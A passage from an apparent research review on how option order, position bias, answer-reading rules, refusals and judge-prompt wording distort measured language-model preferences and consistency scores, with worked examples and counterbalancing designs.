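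Mehta also padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths similar, and the average index barely changed (0.391 against 0.394) when he kept only closely matched prompts. Prompt length is therefore an unlikely cause. His 24-token limit on replies is a more serious problem. It is hardly enough for a model to reason and then answer, so some of the unreadable replies may be unfinished. The index also includes noise, since the best of five results will exceed the worst even if the format has no effect. Qwen's index of 0.024 is therefore close to no sensitivity.

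### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They wrote 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, layout and labels, and tested seven models on six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of reading a written reply. For two of the open-ended benchmarks, fixed rules extracted the answer or compared its words with the correct answer.

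The researchers then scored written replies with a judging model, which was given the question and the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judging model, its accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest score under likelihood scoring, 25%, is what guessing among four options would achieve. Several templates asked for a sentence such as "The answer is C", and a score based on the first letter after the prompt can miss an answer that comes late in the sentence.

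Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings of four open-weight models under each pair of templates, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ranking on GPQA Diamond therefore still depended heavily on the template.

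Rules can work as well as a judging model if they recognize equivalent answers. On mathematics problems, where the rules simplified expressions before comparing them, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. Switching from rules to a judging model also made older models' scores vary less across templates. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Hua and colleagues therefore reject the idea that newer models avoid the problem simply because they are more advanced.

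In their human check, however, three annotators judged the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions received the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, as it did when GPT-6.1-sol received the options in reverse order.

This matters more for preferences than for benchmarks, because a transitivity test depends on each individual choice, while a benchmark needs a stable average. The human check also misses switches from one wrong answer to another, which would be changes of choice in a preference study. But the annotators marked ambiguous replies as wrong, so some of the changes may reflect unclear wording. The check covered one model per benchmark and did not vary the order of the options.

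### The judging model's own sensitivity

A judging model is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdict may depend on how that prompt is worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), who raise this point against Hua and colleagues by name in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judging models on 880 items. They gave each model two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to measure how often the verdict changed without any change in wording.

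The measure is the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between identical repeats. For example, Llama 3 8B always gave a summary the same coherence rating when the prompt was repeated, but did so for only 66.8% of items when the prompt was reworded, a loss of 33.2 percentage points. The table averages this loss over the models whose repeats were consistent enough for the comparison.

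| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The researchers set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They treated models from one company as related evidence, since such models share training data and methods. On that basis, only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceed 2 points. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the coherence loss fell to 7.4 points.

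This reply does not overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, because none of its tasks involves matching a model's response to a known answer. Matching is easier than rating coherence. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a second judging model, and on their three multiple-choice benchmarks the judging model agreed almost perfectly with the human annotators. Neither study tested whether rewording the judging prompt affects matching, but there is little reason to expect a large effect. The objection is stronger when a judging model has to decide which text is better.

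Two other studies support the objection for that harder use. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to rating instructions, and all seven models fell short of the consistency standard on at least one criterion. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. That test used only ten questions and 20 repeats per prompt, and a majority can change by chance when a model is close to undecided, so the wording didn't cause all of those changes.

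*JudgeSense* also shows that noise can hide sensitivity, which is probably a problem in the eight-order test by Song and colleagues too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, the measured loss shrank by 40% to 86%, depending on the task. It shrank because the model's agreement with itself had dropped further than its agreement across wordings, not because the model had become steadier.

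### Accuracy results and preference results

The code-completion test and the studies by Sclar, Su, Mehta and Hua with their colleagues all measure accuracy. They show that layout can change a score, and Mehta's study shows that unreadable replies explain most of the change. None of them measures how far layout changes a preference, so their figures should not be used to estimate that effect. For example, a 20-point spread in accuracy does not imply that one in five preferences would change.

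The comparison of two responses in *JudgeSense* is closer to a preference question, because the model must say which is better and people can reasonably disagree. The loss from rewording averaged 4.5 points, ranging from none in one of two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to 13.1 points in Llama 4 Scout. These figures do not cover changes in punctuation or spacing.

The portfolio study gives more direct evidence about preferences, since a compact layout almost removed the risk aversion measured in Llama 3.1 8B. But one small model on one task cannot show how common such changes are.

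Errors in reading answers are easier to notice in an accuracy study than in a preference study. If a format lowers accuracy from 90% to 25%, the researcher knows that something has gone wrong and can look for unreadable replies. A preference study has no correct answers to compare against, so when a format changes the share of risky choices from 60% to 40%, the researcher can't tell from the figures which one is wrong, if either, and has to check separately whether the answers were read correctly.

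### How each reading method can create a false change

Researchers can measure a model's choice by comparing the probabilities of A and B as the first token of the reply, but the same letter can correspond to several tokens. Suppose a model gives A with a leading space a probability of 30%, A without a space 25%, B with a leading space 35% and B without a space 2%. A researcher who compares only the tokens with a space records B. Adding both versions of each letter gives A, by 55% to 37%. A change in spacing can shift probability between the two versions and so change the recorded choice, even if the model's preference for A over B stays the same.

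The letters may also receive very little of the probability. If 98% goes to openings such as "Based on", with 1.2% on A and 0.8% on B, rescaling the two letters to 100% gives A a 60% share. This figure describes only the rare replies that open with a letter, and most replies may end with B. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues found that the first token and the written answer can often disagree, and a layout that changes how replies begin can change how often they do. Researchers who use this method should therefore report the letters' total probability.

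The letter A is also an English word, so the probability of the token A includes replies such as "A cautious investor would take B". This happens whichever portfolio is labelled A, so the error looks the same as label bias.

Extracting a letter from the written reply avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on the extraction rule. The table shows two hypothetical cases in which a model always chooses the riskier portfolio and the choice is clear from every reply.

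| Wording of the reply | Rule | Recorded when the riskier portfolio is B | Recorded when the riskier portfolio is A | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Between A and B, I choose …" | First letter | A, the safer one | A, the riskier one | The choice flips with the order |
| "I choose … rather than …" | Last letter | A, the safer one | B, the safer one | A steady preference for the safer portfolio |

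With the first rule, a stable preference looks like complete position bias. The second rule is more dangerous because it reverses the preference without producing any flips, so checking consistency across orders would not reveal the error. Real replies vary in wording, and a new format can change how common each wording is, so a rule that worked well with one format may fail with another.

Software can also restrict the model's output to A or B. Mehta recommends such enforced formats where a program has to process the reply. These formats remove unreadable answers, but a model that would have refused or asked for more information now has to produce a letter. That letter may reflect label bias more than content.

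Reading the full text of a reply catches answers that a simple rule misses, such as "I would take the portfolio with the 12% return". It also reveals when a reply names one option, then reconsiders and chooses the other. But a short token limit can cut off a reply before the verdict, so Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judging model 1,024 tokens. In *Tampered ML*, several models reasoned for longer when the original proposal came second. A tight limit would cut off more replies in that order, and a researcher could mistake the missing answers for an order effect.

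A judging model can do this reading for thousands of replies. It is safest to have it only name the option that the reply chose, or report that the reply chose none. If the judging model also sees the original question, it may interpret a vague reply as the answer it would have given itself, which adds its own position bias to the data. Hua and colleagues explicitly instructed their judging model not to answer the question. Researchers should still read a sample of replies from every order and format themselves, because a judging error that occurs in only one of them creates a false change in the measured choices.

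### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies contain no choice at all. Researchers measuring accuracy can count these as wrong, as Mehta did. A preference question has no wrong answer, so researchers often drop such replies and calculate percentages from the rest. This biases the percentages unless the missing choices would have split between the options in the same proportions as the others.

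Suppose a researcher asks the portfolio question 100 times in each order, and the model refuses or answers unclearly more often when the riskier portfolio comes second.

| Order | Riskier | Safer | No usable answer | Riskier, if missing replies are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier portfolio first | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% |
| Riskier portfolio second | 20 | 45 | 35 | 31% |
| Both orders | 65 | 90 | 45 | 42% |

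After dropping the missing replies, the researcher would report a preference for the safer portfolio. The log-odds of choosing the riskier one are 0 in one order and −0.81 in the other, so the formula for a plain swap gives a preference strength of −0.41 and a position term of 0.41. But the model chose the safer portfolio equally often in both orders. The order changed how often it chose the riskier portfolio and how often it gave no answer.

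If all 45 missing replies had favoured the riskier portfolio, its share would have been 110 of 200, or 55%. If none had, it would have been 65 of 200, or 32.5%. The data therefore don't establish which portfolio the model would choose more often if it always answered. Asking again until the model gives a valid letter doesn't solve this, because it produces the same percentages as dropping the missing replies.

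Models can differ widely in how often they fail to give a valid answer. On the *JudgeSense* task of choosing the more relevant passage, Claude Sonnet refused in 24.7% of cases and gave a malformed answer in another 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 5.1%, and the other 23 models never refused. Comparing only valid answers would therefore use about half of Sonnet's attempts and almost all of the other models'.

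The same study includes a case in which unreadable output resembled position bias. When Claude Sonnet was asked to choose the better response, its share of A answers was only 4.5%, as if it strongly avoided the first option. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute this to their software's failure to read the answers, not to position, since 43% of the output was malformed. The run also stopped after 44 of the 260 planned comparisons.

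When a model refuses to choose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, the refusal may reflect an objection to both outcomes, and treating it as a missing vote for one of them would misrepresent the response. An answer that is unreadable only because it has a code fence around it, however, can be recovered with better software. Researchers should therefore count refusals and unreadable replies separately, and report both alongside the choices for each order and format.

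## How an order effect changes a consistency score

A consistency score reflects a model's preferences and its position bias, but also the pairs and orders that the researcher happened to choose. The formula for a plain swap shows how these combine. For two options x and y, with preference strength Δ and position term δ, the log-odds of choosing x are

Δ + δ when x comes first, and Δ − δ when x comes second.

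*DIAL* (2026) applies this additive model to language models that judge text, and credits the classical version to Davidson and Beaver (1977). The model extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a score u and the preference strength is the difference between two scores, Δ = u_x − u_y. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends including an additive bias term in any ranking built from pairwise verdicts.

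### The flip condition

At temperature 0, the model chooses x whenever the log-odds of x are positive. If |Δ| is greater than |δ|, Δ + δ and Δ − δ have the same sign, so the model makes the same choice in both orders. If |Δ| is smaller than |δ|, the signs differ and the choice changes with the order. The model then picks the first option if δ is positive and the second if δ is negative.

Suppose the preference strengths in a set of questions are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and δ = 1. The model flips on the questions between −1 and 1, which make up 2 of the 8 units, so the flip rate is 25%. If the researcher drops the easier questions and keeps only those between −2 and 2, the rate rises to 50%. If only those between −1 and 1 remain, it is 100%. If the researcher instead adds easy questions to the original set until the strengths are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the rate falls to 10%. The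 model is the same in all four cases, so we can't tell which of two models is more biased by comparing flip rates from studies that used different questions.

Sampling also produces flips. At temperature 1, a model with no order effect that is asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is its probability of choosing x. This probability averages 24% over preference strengths from −4 to 4, almost the same as the flip rate that δ = 1 produces at temperature 0. With δ = 1 at temperature 1, the flip rate is 31%, of which only 7 points are due to order. The eight-order test by Song and colleagues therefore needed repeats in an unchanged order as a baseline.

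The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing x when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. The model picks the first position in both orders with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second position in both with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. Under the additive model, with independent answers at temperature 1, the ratio of the two is

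p₁(1 − p₂) / [(1 − p₁)p₂] = exp(2δ)

The preference strength cancels, so this ratio does not depend on how close the options are. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the counts needed for this ratio for three models that compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The formula gives position terms of about −3.3, −1.2 and −0.3. The study's own statistical model ranks the three the same way, but its estimates are closer to zero (−2.35, −0.57 and −0.11), so the ratio is best used as a rough check. Haiku's figure is especially uncertain because one of its two counts is a single case.

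### False cycles and false coherence

In the extreme case, a model always picks the first option, as Llama 3.2 3B did in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study that tried to infer how much models would pay for particular features. The content of the options doesn't influence such a model's choices, so its transitivity score depends entirely on the orders the researcher chooses.

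The table compares it with a model that has a real ranking (scores of 1.4 for x, 0.7 for y and 0 for z) and a position term of 1. Both answer at temperature 0. In each pair of brackets, the left option comes first in the prompt.

| Orders of the three pairs | Model that always picks the first option | Model that ranks x over y over z, with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (x,y), (y,z), (x,z) | No cycle | No cycle |
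| (x,y), (y,z), (z,x) | Cycle | No cycle |
| (y,x), (z,y), (z,x) | No cycle | Cycle |
| Each pair in a random order | Cycle in 2 of 8 cases | Cycle in 2 of 8 cases |

A model that always picks the first-listed option is perfectly transitive if the researcher lists every pair by one master order, such as the alphabet, because its choices only reproduce that order. If the researcher instead orders the three pairs in a triple so that each option comes first once, the same behaviour produces a cycle. If each pair's order is random, the three pairs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely arrangements, and the model's choices form a cycle in two of them. Over many triples, the cycle rate is therefore a quarter, the same as for fair coin flips, even though the model's answers involve no randomness.

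A master order can also give a misleading score, as the model with a real ranking shows. When the list runs from its least to its most preferred option, as in the third row, the position term is large enough to reverse the two close comparisons but not the distant one. The model picks y over x, z over y, and x over z, which is a cycle, even though its ranking is stable and the position term is constant. When the list runs from most to least preferred, as in the first row, the same model looks perfectly consistent.

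To rule out order effects, Chawla and colleagues repeated their transitivity test within one prompt wording and one presentation order, and still found significant violations for every model and task. But holding the order fixed leaves the position term in every comparison. If the fixed order followed a master list, a single ranking with a position bias could produce such violations. Their main test protects better against this because it pools both orders. The majority choice for each pair then has the same sign as Δ, however large the position term is. The cycle they found among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore unlikely to be a position artifact, although the option letters, which stayed fixed for each pair, could still have contributed.

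Some designs cannot separate preference from position. Suppose a researcher compares every option only with one reference option, which always comes second. Adding δ to the scores of all the other options then fits the data exactly as well as a position term does. A model that always picks the first option would appear to prefer every other option to the reference. *DIAL* gives the general condition for separating the two, which is that no set of option scores alone could reproduce the pattern of orders.

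There is also evidence of false cycles in real judgments, though from old models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed cycles in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three models were about equally good. The more its verdicts depended on position, the more cycles it produced. As the table predicts, showing it both orders instead of one random order per comparison reduced the cycles, by 17% to 44%.

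GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts formed cycles in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the rate expected from coin flips. Reversing the option order changed at least one of the three verdicts in over 96% of cases. Averaging the two orders left many of the model's preferences near 50%, where small remaining differences decide which option is preferred, so averaging did not reduce cycles for this judge.

GPT-4 Turbo still produced some cycles when order changed none of the three verdicts, so position was not the only cause. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles. Reducing position bias therefore doesn't guarantee better transitivity.

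### Agreement without a preference

Asking the same question again in the same order measures only how repeatable the answer is, so a model that always picks the first option gets a perfect score. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), researchers resent 493 requests unchanged to Jev, the decision-interface model from the eight-order test, and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. When they reversed the options, the winner changed in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The final scores barely moved, with a correlation of 0.982 between the two orders, as expected if most flips happen between options that have similar scores.

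The effect can be much larger. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) put psychology survey questions to an early GPT model many times and found some questions on which nearly every run gave the same answer. On a third of these questions, agreement fell below 90% when the researchers reversed the options. On one question, the runs had agreed on a different answer in the original order, but every run chose a kiss from a movie star in the reversed order. A researcher who tested only one order could have reported either answer as a unanimous preference, depending on the order used.

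Showing both orders but ignoring position in the analysis causes a different error. Position pushes the choices in opposite directions in the two orders, so the pooled percentages move towards 50% and content appears to affect the model's choices less than it does. For nearly equal options, the pooled log-odds are about Δ multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first option minus that of choosing the second when the two are equally good. This factor is 0.79 for δ = 1, 0.42 for δ = 2 and 0.07 for δ = 4. *OSCAR* (2026), which derives the factor, found nearly the same result when fitting a whole set of comparisons: as the position effect rose from 0 to 4, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08, but it stayed at 1 when the analysis included a position term.

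An order effect can create a false difference between two sets of questions if position matters more in one than in the other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models favour their own writing by reanalysing experiments in which they chose between human-written and model-written texts. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when the model-written product descriptions were its own, but only 26% when other models had written them. When position decides a choice, each text is chosen once across the two orders. Llama's own descriptions therefore received only a 0.63 share of its choices, compared with 0.83 among items where it chose the same text in both orders.

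Llama chose its own text 19.5 percentage points less often than other models' text in the raw figures, but 1.9 points more often among the items it decided consistently. The apparent bias against its own text came from the position of the options. Across the four sets of comparisons with suitable records, these position effects mostly cancelled out, and the average gap was about −2.5 points by either method.

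### When a change in δ looks like a preference shift

A researcher who compares two wordings in one fixed order observes only Δ + δ, the model's preference plus its position bias, so a change in δ looks the same as a change in Δ. In this constructed example, the model slightly prefers x under both wordings (Δ = 0.2), but the second wording moves its position bias from the first option to the second.

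| Wording | δ | Chooses x when x comes first | Chooses x when x comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 73% | 35% |
| Reworded | −0.6 | 40% | 69% |

With x always first, the share choosing x drops from 73% to 40%, and the researcher would report that the rewording reversed the preference. With x always second, the share nearly doubles, which suggests the opposite. The average log-odds across both orders are 0.2 in each row. Real shifts can also go unnoticed. If δ is 3 and the temperature is 0, a preference can move from −0.5 to 0.5 without changing any recorded choice, because the model always picks the first option.

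At least one recent model's position bias changes with the form of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models for their verdicts in several forms and varied the order of the answers. GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict openly, but towards the last by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and 12.9 in forced choices. A study that used a single order and switched from the open form to yes/no questions would have recorded a change of opinion from the shift in bias alone. But GPT-5 mini was the exception. Of the 90 combinations the study checked, 20 showed a detectable order effect, and most of those involved this model.

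### The portfolio study in full

Buchanan and Foster published the most complete measurement for applying the additive model to preferences. They tested seven open-weight and five closed models on portfolios from a grid of 170 combinations of return and risk. They estimated risk aversion from pairs with a real trade-off, 680 for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones, and showed each pair in both orders.

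For the open-weight models, they fitted the logit of A minus the logit of B by the regression

logit gap = δ + θ₁(μ_A − μ_B) + θ₂(R_A − R_B) + error

where μ is the expected return, R = σ² + μ² combines return and risk, and the constant δ is the position term (α in their notation). The sharpness κ equals θ₁, and the risk aversion β equals −θ₂/θ₁. A model that ignored position would have a constant of zero. Six of the seven had a positive constant, meaning that they favoured the first option, and Gemma 4 31B favoured the second.

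On the utility scale (δ/κ), one unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return. Listing an option first had the same effect as adding 3.6 units to its utility for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B. For Gemma 4 31B, listing an option second had the same effect as adding 0.4 units. Gemma's position term in log-odds was larger than those of several other models, but its choices depended so strongly on utility differences that the bias had little effect on its trade-offs.

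They also tested six conditions that choices should meet if they reflect a stable utility. Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters, and reflexivity is the index for identical portfolios. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio that is better on both return and risk. Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio improves step by step from worse than a reference to better. Every model with available results fully met monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity is the share of testable triples without a cycle. Independence means that adding a third portfolio worse than both others leaves the log-odds between the original two unchanged. Its index is 1 when the log-odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows.

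| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
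| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet has perfect transitivity but zero reflexivity. Both are possible because Buchanan and Foster calculated transitivity after averaging each comparison over both orders, which removes the position term. The high transitivity scores are therefore evidence of stable underlying rankings. They don't show how consistent the models would look in a study that used one order per pair, where the false cycles in the earlier table could occur. The transitivity score also leaves out triples whose first two comparisons don't form a chain.

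Models scored lowest on reflexivity and independence, and reflexivity was the lower of the two in every model except Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma 4 31B, adding an irrelevant third portfolio changed the log-odds between the original two by at least 2.7 on average. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also causes the failures of independence, because models with low reflexivity tend to score low on independence too. The table gives this only weak support, since the correlation between the two columns is about 0.24. Clear exceptions include Gemma 2 9B, which treats identical portfolios fairly evenly but scores 0.327 on independence, and Gemini, which has a reflexivity of zero but scores 0.802 on independence.

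The tests were repeated on the open-weight models, once with a compact layout and once with a more neutral wording. Monotonicity remained perfect and transitivity stayed between 0.89 and 1.00, but reflexivity changed much more. Ministral's rose from 0.088 to 0.725 in the compact layout, while Gemma 2's fell from 0.797 to 0.173 with the neutral wording. Ministral's estimated risk aversion also fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both variants. Because that estimate already averages over the two orders, a constant change in δ can't explain the fall. The new prompts changed how Ministral traded return against risk as well as how it responded to position.

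Training can reduce the bias. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility, with added terms that penalized position effects, the model's position term fell to −0.004 and its reflexivity rose to 0.994.

The position term δ includes any preference for the letter A, because the first option always carried that label. The main estimates come from single-token answers without reasoning. They may not apply to a model that reasons before answering, since the small test with reasoning found larger position terms.

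### Whether the position term is constant

The calculations so far used one δ for all pairs. The identical portfolios test this assumption directly. Since Δ = 0 for these pairs, the log-odds gap between the two letters should equal the δ from the trade-off questions. A reflexivity index R corresponds to a gap of ln(2/R − 1). Because the published index is an average over many prompts, this conversion gives a minimum for the average size of the gap.

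| Model | δ in trade-off questions | Size of the gap for identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | at least 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | at least 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | at least 1.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | at least 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | at least 4.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | at least 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | at least 10.6 |

Only Gemma 2 9B is compatible with a constant term. In the other models, position has a stronger effect when the content gives no reason to choose, about twice as strong in Llama 3.1 8B and far more in Gemma 4 31B. Identical options are an unusual prompt, and a model may handle them differently from real choices. But the term also varies among ordinary pairs, as the sign change in Qwen 3 8B showed. The predicted difficulty of a choice and the levels of return and risk together explained 16% to 31% of the variation in position bias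 across pairs, depending on the model.

Buchanan and Foster drew ten random samples of pairs from the grid, and each model's average position term barely changed between samples, so this variation is not due to which pairs they drew. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that the direction of the bias changed with the options' quality. Models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later options when they were worse.

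If δ varies, the flip condition still holds for each pair, but the average δ no longer predicts the flip rate. Suppose that δ is 1 on half of the earlier questions and −1 on the other half, with Δ spread evenly from −4 to 4. The average δ is zero, but the model flips on 25% of the questions. Something similar probably happened with Jev. In the second study in *JEV versus LLMs*, its average position bias was only 0.003 on the probability scale, but reversing the order changed 8.5% of the winners, compared with 1.4% when the question was simply repeated. In the first study, the average bias was larger, at 0.036 towards the second option, but the flip rate was nearly the same. An average position term near zero therefore doesn't show that order has no effect on a model's choices.

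## Counterbalancing the options and correcting what remains

Counterbalancing comes from experiments with people. A participant who works through several tasks may tire or improve, so researchers give the tasks to different participants in different orders and average the results. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) applies the same idea to lists of answer options, citing Bradley (1958) on designs that also balance which condition comes directly before which. Counterbalancing is easier with a model because, unlike a person, it doesn't remember its earlier answers if each prompt starts a new conversation. A researcher can therefore ask it the same question in every order.

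### Designs and their costs

The table gives the number of prompts per question, before any repeats.

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | What it balances | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 | Which of any two options comes first | Outer options stay outer, inner ones stay inner |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 4 | 10 | Each option takes each position once | Most neighbours stay together |
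| Latin square balanced for neighbours | 2 | 4 | 10 | Positions, and which option directly follows which | Effects of longer sequences |
| m random orders | m | m | m | Everything, but only on average | Exact balance within a question |
| All permutations | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 | Every order | Labels still tied to positions |

Asking in both orders covers every permutation of two options, but with four options, an order and its reverse put each option in only two of the four positions. A model that favours the first and last positions would favour the same two options both times.

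Rotation repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list until every option has been in every position. For options w, x, y and z, the orders are wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy. But x directly follows w in three of these four orders, and w is never next to y. With ten options, each option directly follows the same option in nine of the ten orders.

An option's neighbours can affect how often a model chooses it. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) varied the position of the wrong answer most similar to the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku chose it at a rate of 43.6% when it was next to the correct answer and 33.4% when it was further away. Accuracy was about 67% in both cases, so these must be percentages of the wrong answers, not of all questions. If two options in a preference question are nearly the same, rotation will leave them either adjacent in most prompts or apart in most prompts.

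A better Latin square fixes this without adding prompts. In the orders wxzy, xywz, yzxw and zwyx, each option takes each position once and directly follows each other option once. Each option also comes before each other option in exactly two of the four orders. Such squares exist for every even number of options, but three or five options require two squares, which doubles the number of prompts.

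No set of four orders finds every order effect. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) ran eight models through all 24 orders of four-option questions. On average, the models changed their choice on 37.7% of questions under rotation and on 47.2% under all 24 orders. About one in ten questions with a stable answer under rotation had an unstable one under another balanced set of four orders. Rotation still ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, so it is adequate for comparing models but not for showing that a particular answer is stable.

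Random orders are easy to program and work with any number of prompts, but small samples are rarely balanced. Four random orders of four options put a given option in each position exactly once only 9% of the time. With two options and a constant position term δ, the average log-odds from m random orders has an error with standard deviation δ/√m. For δ = 3 and m = 4, that is 1.5, three times a preference strength of 0.5. Averaging two prompts in opposite orders would remove this error. Random orders therefore make more sense when the researcher averages over hundreds of questions or has too many options to rotate.

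In all these designs, the first option can keep the label A, because averaging removes position and label bias together. Labels must be crossed with positions to find out which of the two causes the bias, or when a label would otherwise stay with the same content, as happens with the random letters drawn once per pair in the study by Chawla and colleagues.

Full crossing takes 576 prompts for four options, but four prompts are enough if position and label effects simply add:

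| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: w | B: x | C: y | D: z |
| 2 | C: x | D: w | A: z | B: y |
| 3 | D: y | C: z | B: w | A: x |
| 4 | B: z | A: y | D: x | C: w |

In this design, each option appears once in each position and once under each label, and each label appears once in each position. Ten options take ten prompts. The design doesn't exist for two options, which need all four combinations of option order and label order. However, labels out of alphabetical order may make the question harder to answer, as they appeared to for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

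### What balancing leaves in single answers

Counterbalancing the options stops a bias from favouring one of them on average, but each individual answer is still as biased as before. Rahman and Salam's results show why this matters.

One study gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, such as how a family should share responsibilities. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, written to reflect the values of ten groups of societies, including Nordic Europe, Eastern Europe and Confucian Asia. Within each of seven subject areas, the study used Latin squares to order the answers so that each group's answer appeared almost equally often in each of the ten positions. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, in 20.2% of cases on average, about twice the 10% expected by chance.

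Rahman and Salam measured position bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly across positions and 1 when they all fall on one position. It ranged from 0.051 to 0.088 across the ten groups, and they attribute these low values to their Latin square.

A Latin square ensures that the Nordic answer doesn't win because it is listed first more often. It doesn't reduce the models' tendency to favour certain positions, which V measures. If a model always picked the first option, a perfectly balanced square would give each group about 10% of the choices, but V for position would still be 1.

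The tendency was also larger than suggested by the word "negligible", which they use for any V below 0.10. In nine of the ten groups, models chose an answer disproportionately often when it came first. When models chose the Eastern European answer, it was in the first position 15.5% of the time and in the eighth 6.4% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be 10%. Even if a model chose the first of ten positions 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time, V would be only 0.10. Pooling 17 models can lower V further, since those that favour early positions partly cancel those that favour late ones.

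The 36,977 recorded choices are just under 17 models × 2,182 dilemmas, so each model evidently saw each dilemma in only one order. A human experiment would spread orders over participants in the same way. This design supports the overall Nordic result, but not a claim about which answer a model prefers for a particular dilemma. Testing such a claim would require all ten orders of each dilemma, or 21,820 prompts per model.

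### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders pulls the result towards 50%, as pooling the choices does, but averaging the log-odds avoids this. Suppose the preference is Δ = 0.5 and the order effect is δ = 3, both in log-odds. The model chooses the preferred option with probability 0.971 when it is first (log-odds 3.5) and 0.076 when it is second (log-odds −2.5). The mean probability is 0.523, which looks like near indifference, whereas it would be 0.622 without the order effect. Averaging the log-odds gives (3.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0.5, which converts back to 0.622.

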